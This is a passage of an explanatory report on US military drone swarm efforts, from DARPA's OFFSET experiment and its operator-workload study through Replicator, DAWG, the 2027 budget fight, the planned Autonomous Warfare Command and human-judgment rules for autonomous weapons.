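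DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) listed "combined collaborative operations" by both teams, with more than 300 robots, among the achievements. That description is generous, since the teams split the town in half and did not talk to each other directly, and a Raytheon commander recalled that they "largely ignored" the other swarm. The total also seems to count all the robots that were ready, not just those in use. In the largest joint session, Raytheon set out 140 physical robots and added 50 simulated ones, but its two commanders deployed only 110 of the 190.

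### How hard the commander had to work

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of Raytheon's two commanders during 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and other sensors picked up speech and background noise. About every five seconds, software turned the readings into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377, or about 3 percent, reached that level. "Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?", the resulting paper, concluded that one person could.

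Some periods were more difficult than the average suggests. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16 percent of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest continuous overload, a little over four minutes, came the next day, while the team was restarting faulty systems and using only 30 simulated robots. Faults and time pressure seem to have contributed to overload at least as much as the number of robots did.

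Both commanders disliked choosing robots one by one, but they had to when they could not trust the automatic choice, for instance when a real drone might take off near staff on the ground instead of a simulated one. This fits the fan-out formula well, because a commander who has to pick individual robots loses most of the benefit of group orders.

The 3 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. About a sixth of the scores came from missions simulated in a hotel conference room on a rainy day. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers never measured visual workload, which was probably one of the largest parts of the job. Instead, they used average values from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The study shows that an expert can command a group of this kind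 for hours, but a soldier with a few weeks of training might find it much harder.

### After the final experiment

DARPA planned to test the swarm next at the Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment, an event at Fort Benning in early 2022 where soldiers would try out new equipment. Scott Ponsor, a DARPA contractor, said in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) that a trained soldier would command the swarm instead of an engineer and then judge how ready it was. Army Recognition reported that Raytheon's team had a DARPA contract to take part, and C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that both companies intended to go.

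Thompson (2022) reported in *AEWE 2022 hones Army modernization advances at Soldier and small unit level* that the Army event lasted four months and ended on 29 March 2022. But neither DARPA nor the Army appears to have published a soldier's assessment of OFFSET, and there is no clear public confirmation that the swarm flew there. This gap is frustrating because the test could have answered the main doubt about the workload study.

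There is also no public sign that a service adopted either system as a whole. Chung said in December 2021 that the capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations", but DARPA had not announced a timetable for fielding them. It had invited 35 people, mostly from acquisition and research offices, to watch at Fort Campbell, but OFFSET, like Perdix, had no named buyer. Northrop's software outlasted the program, and in 2023 Taranta and colleagues wrote that the company and the US government were still maintaining it. Parts of it could therefore have been used in later Pentagon work on commanding mixed groups of drones, though their paper does not name a service that was using it.

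## Replicator and its successors

Replicator was a plan to buy autonomous systems, unlike Perdix, LOCUST and OFFSET, which were research projects that left the question of a buyer for later. On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. An attritable drone is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it, though they may use it again. Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in "mass", its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. She gave the job to DIU, which had once looked for companies to copy Perdix.

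Thousands of drones on separate missions would have met that goal without operating as a swarm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), some observers thought Replicator could lead to swarming, but that would probably need further advances in AI or communications. The main argument for buying in bulk, as with Perdix, was that cheap drones cost more to shoot down than to replace.

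### How the Pentagon chose and paid

A new committee of senior officials, which Hicks chaired with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, oversaw the choice of systems. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), officials first asked Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, what missions it needed drones for. They then surveyed the drones that the services were already developing or buying and judged them against a set of criteria. The unit also planned to advertise for new products to fill the gaps.

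*Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study based on 29 interviews, reports that the directors of SCO and DARPA sat on the same committee. The offices behind Perdix and OFFSET therefore had a say in Replicator, but this does not show that Replicator used their swarm software.

Starting from existing drones was a sensible way to avoid the problem Perdix had run into. Many of the chosen systems already belonged to a funded program in one of the services, but the services gave higher priority to ships, fighters and long-range missiles. One former official told Haley and colleagues that Replicator "turned those autonomy orphans into winners". Hicks also skipped the usual requirements process, in which the Joint Staff studies and approves a need before anyone budgets for it.

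DIU did not have enough money for the first purchases, so the Pentagon asked to move $300 million out of other programs. For fiscal 2024, moving more than $15 million or 20 percent of a procurement line, whichever was less, required agreement from leaders of four congressional committees. DIU spent much more time on these negotiations than it had expected. The services objected most strongly when they discovered they would pay for much of Replicator at the expense of their own projects.

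DIU then signed contracts with the manufacturers, and the services received the drones. The services still had to train operators, work out tactics, find storage and pay for repairs every year. They started planning for this late because Hicks had announced Replicator without first coordinating with them. Haley and colleagues considered these changes the biggest bureaucratic obstacle to getting new technology into use, however quickly the Pentagon bought it.

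### What it bought

The Pentagon named only some of its choices, citing security. The confirmed ones include:

- **Switchblade 600**, from AeroVironment, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it.
- **Altius-600**, from Anduril, which can also serve as a loitering munition.
- **Ghost-X**, also from Anduril, a small drone.
- **C-100**, from Performance Drone Works, another small drone.

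The Pentagon reportedly also chose Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed submarine, and it chose uncrewed boats that it did not name. The Congressional Research Service does not describe any of these systems as able to coordinate with the others when delivered.

That ability was supposed to come from software. In 2024 DIU chose seven companies to work on communications that would hold up in combat and on "collaborative autonomy", which would let uncrewed systems work as a team. This was the part of Replicator closest to Perdix, but it was harder in one respect, because the China Lake swarm used identical aircraft, while Replicator's software had to work with both flying and non-flying machines from several manufacturers.

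DIU tried to buy swarming software separately from the drones, so that an update could add swarming to drones the services already had. Haley and colleagues found two drawbacks to this approach. When a drone fails, the company that built it and the company that wrote its software each have a reason to blame the other. Security rules and limited bandwidth also prevented remote updates, so technicians had to update the drones in person. The Perdix team could add a maneuver within hours at China Lake because the engineers and all the drones were in one place. Updating thousands of drones scattered around the Pacific would take far longer.

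### What arrived by the deadline

DIU said Replicator was on track to deliver the planned quantities by August 2025, but those quantities are secret. Haley and colleagues found only one public update on deliveries, a DIU official's statement that the Pentagon had received "hundreds" of Switchblades. The Congressional Research Service cited a former defense official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems in total by that summer.

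These accounts could all be true if DIU was counting drones ordered or delivered, while the former official was counting drones in the hands of troops. But Replicator very probably missed its target. Hicks had promised to field thousands of drones, not just order them, and the Pentagon would have had good reason to announce success if it had succeeded.

An opinion piece in Defense One, *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, argued that the drones the Pentagon chose had persistent technical faults, worked poorly with existing command systems, and were too expensive and slow to build in quantity. Some of the systems the Pentagon considered were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The piece doesn't name the faulty drones or give failure rates, so it is hard to judge how widespread the problems were.

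It also argued that Replicator had failed to buy software that could command large groups of different drones. DIU had hired companies to work on this, so the program must have failed to get a product that worked well enough. The criticism is still convincing, because in January 2026 the Pentagon opened a new competition for much the same kind of software.

Finally, critics complained that Replicator had no permanent place in the Pentagon. It depended on the deputy secretary's attention and on money from other programs. Members of Congress said they had trouble getting information about it, and some companies called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing". Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system could meet Replicator's timetable only in very limited circumstances.

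Replicator's defenders reply that the drones were only part of its purpose. Doug Beck, then DIU's director, said in 2023 that Replicator was "first and foremost about transforming internal processes". Haley and colleagues concluded that pressure from senior leaders and the Pentagon's existing contracting powers could together speed up buying without new laws. Their study is careful, but one of them had worked for DIU's deputy director, and they finished it before the final results were known. The method also relied heavily on Hicks, who left office with the Biden administration in January 2025.

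The Pentagon's next steps are better evidence for the defenders. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition that September, the kind of bulk purchase Hicks had wanted. Replicator's influence is hard to judge, though, because the war in Ukraine and President Trump's June 2025 order to buy American drones would have pushed the Pentagon in the same direction.

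### DAWG and the search for an orchestrator

The Pentagon split Replicator up in 2025. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved its second phase, on defenses against small drones, to a new task force. Late in the year, the original effort passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under US Special Operations Command.

DAWG emphasized software more than Replicator had. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" that works alongside technology companies to test "orchestration tools for autonomy", programs that let one person direct many drones of different types. In a related example, Defense One reported that the company Shield AI is to put its Hivemind pilot software into LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, in the hope that the same software can run on any cheap airframe.

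On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize challenge for an orchestrator, software that lets one operator command a mixed fleet of drones. OFFSET's command interfaces addressed a similar problem, but the new software must manage vehicles from many companies, at sea as well as in the air and on land. The Pentagon said on 19 November that the program had advanced, but gave no scores or winners. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge ends.

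The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also set up Swarm Forge, a project in which elite combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Neither Swarm Forge nor DAWG appears to have published the results of a swarm trial. DARPA has described a smaller experiment in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The experiment went beyond the Perdix test at China Lake by including targets to find, but a test of four vehicles reveals little about how to coordinate a hundred.

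### The $54.6 billion request

For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked for about 240 times as much money for DAWG as it had received the year before.

| Fiscal year | Recipient | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Replicator | $300 million | Moved from other programs |
| 2024 | Replicator | $200 million | Appropriated |
| 2025 | Replicator | $500 million | Requested; no appropriation, according to Haley and colleagues |
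| 2026 | DAWG | $225.9 million | Allocated |
| 2027 | DAWG | $54.6 billion | Requested; no final figure as of early December 2026 |

Only about $1 billion of the 2027 request was in the ordinary defense budget. The administration wanted the rest through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. DAWG would then have had up to five years to commit the money, which would have helped because technology changes quickly and DAWG did not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to spend $54.6 billion in one year. But using reconciliation made nearly the whole plan depend on a separate bill.

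Congress has shown little interest in passing a third reconciliation bill. By August, none of the congressional spending bills included the reconciliation money, and DAWG was among those that lost the most, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). The House bill gave DAWG $1 billion, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary. Senator Mitch McConnell, who presented the Senate bill, told Defense Daily it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third reconciliation bill.

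The Senate bill, still a committee draft in mid-November, would provide more money than the House's. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG's work, to be spread across the services. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the total would be about 7 percent of what the administration wanted. Even the House's $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's 2026 budget.

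The senators objected mainly to the method. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that progress on drones and other priorities needed steady yearly funding, and noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Giving the new money to the services could also help with the problem that delayed Perdix, since a service with its own drone budget has less reason to wait for another office to pay.

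The same Senate bill would add $150 million for the Army and $70 million for the Navy to buy more Coyotes, the drone that LOCUST used. These are the Block 2 and non-kinetic Block 3 versions, so the money is probably for shooting down or disabling other drones, not for launching swarms.

### A command for drones

While Congress argued over the money, Hegseth gave a single manager authority over most smaller drones, uncrewed boats and ground robots, and over swarming software. He did so in a memo of 29 June, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). (Department of War has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) The manager can direct changes to the services' drone budgets and decide when a drone is ready for mass production. DAWG now reports to this manager, although its staff stayed where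 they were.

These powers address Replicator's lack of an institutional home, but they do not cover using the drones in combat. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command for that, and he announced the plan on 30 September with a target date of 1 October 2027. Senators had already put a four-star command for robotic warfare in their draft of the annual defense policy bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth also wants each service to create career paths for specialists in autonomous systems. Perdix never had such specialists, and without them a service would have trouble keeping any swarm in use.

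The Autonomous Warfare Command is for now a plan with a small team working on it. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee to lead it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A full combatant command needs an act of Congress. If Congress doesn't pass one, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has, which would probably create a weaker organization.

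### Human control of large swarms

Replicator bought weapons, whereas Perdix drones decided only where to fly. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It contains the rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" that 60 Minutes quoted in its Perdix broadcast. The directive requires developers to test the weapons under realistic conditions. If a weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, senior officials usually have to approve it before development and again before fielding.

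The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and a large swarm would make such approval almost impossible. If an operator needed five seconds per target, the interaction time in the OFFSET example, approving one target for each of 1,000 drones would take about 83 minutes, longer than many small drones can stay in the air. Defense One reported growing anxiety in Congress that the directive does not suit operations on this scale, and argued that keeping a person in the loop becomes mathematically impossible with thousands of drones.

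That argument is right about approving attacks one by one, but a commander could probably still comply by deciding before launch where the swarm may attack, for how long and what kinds of target. The main disagreement is over whether this is enough human judgment once the drones divide the targets among themselves. In a swarm that adjusts to losses, a second drone might take over a target several minutes after an enemy shot down the first. By then civilians may have moved into the area, and the original decision might no longer be a good one.

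Frequent updates also complicate testing, because the directive calls for new checks of a weapon's safety features when developers change its software. In Ukraine, according to Haley and colleagues, new jamming methods and other countermeasures can make a drone obsolete in as little as three months. Testers of a mixed swarm would need to check several types of drone, each with its own updates, both separately and together. The Pentagon would then have to choose between testing thoroughly and updating its drones quickly enough to keep up with the enemy.

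Hegseth's June memo makes that choice more awkward. The new portfolio manager sets the safety certification standards for these systems and must get them to troops quickly. The Pentagon's policy office still leads on any change to the rules for autonomous weapons, but it must coordinate with the manager, and Hegseth tells the whole department in the memo that "speed of execution is paramount".
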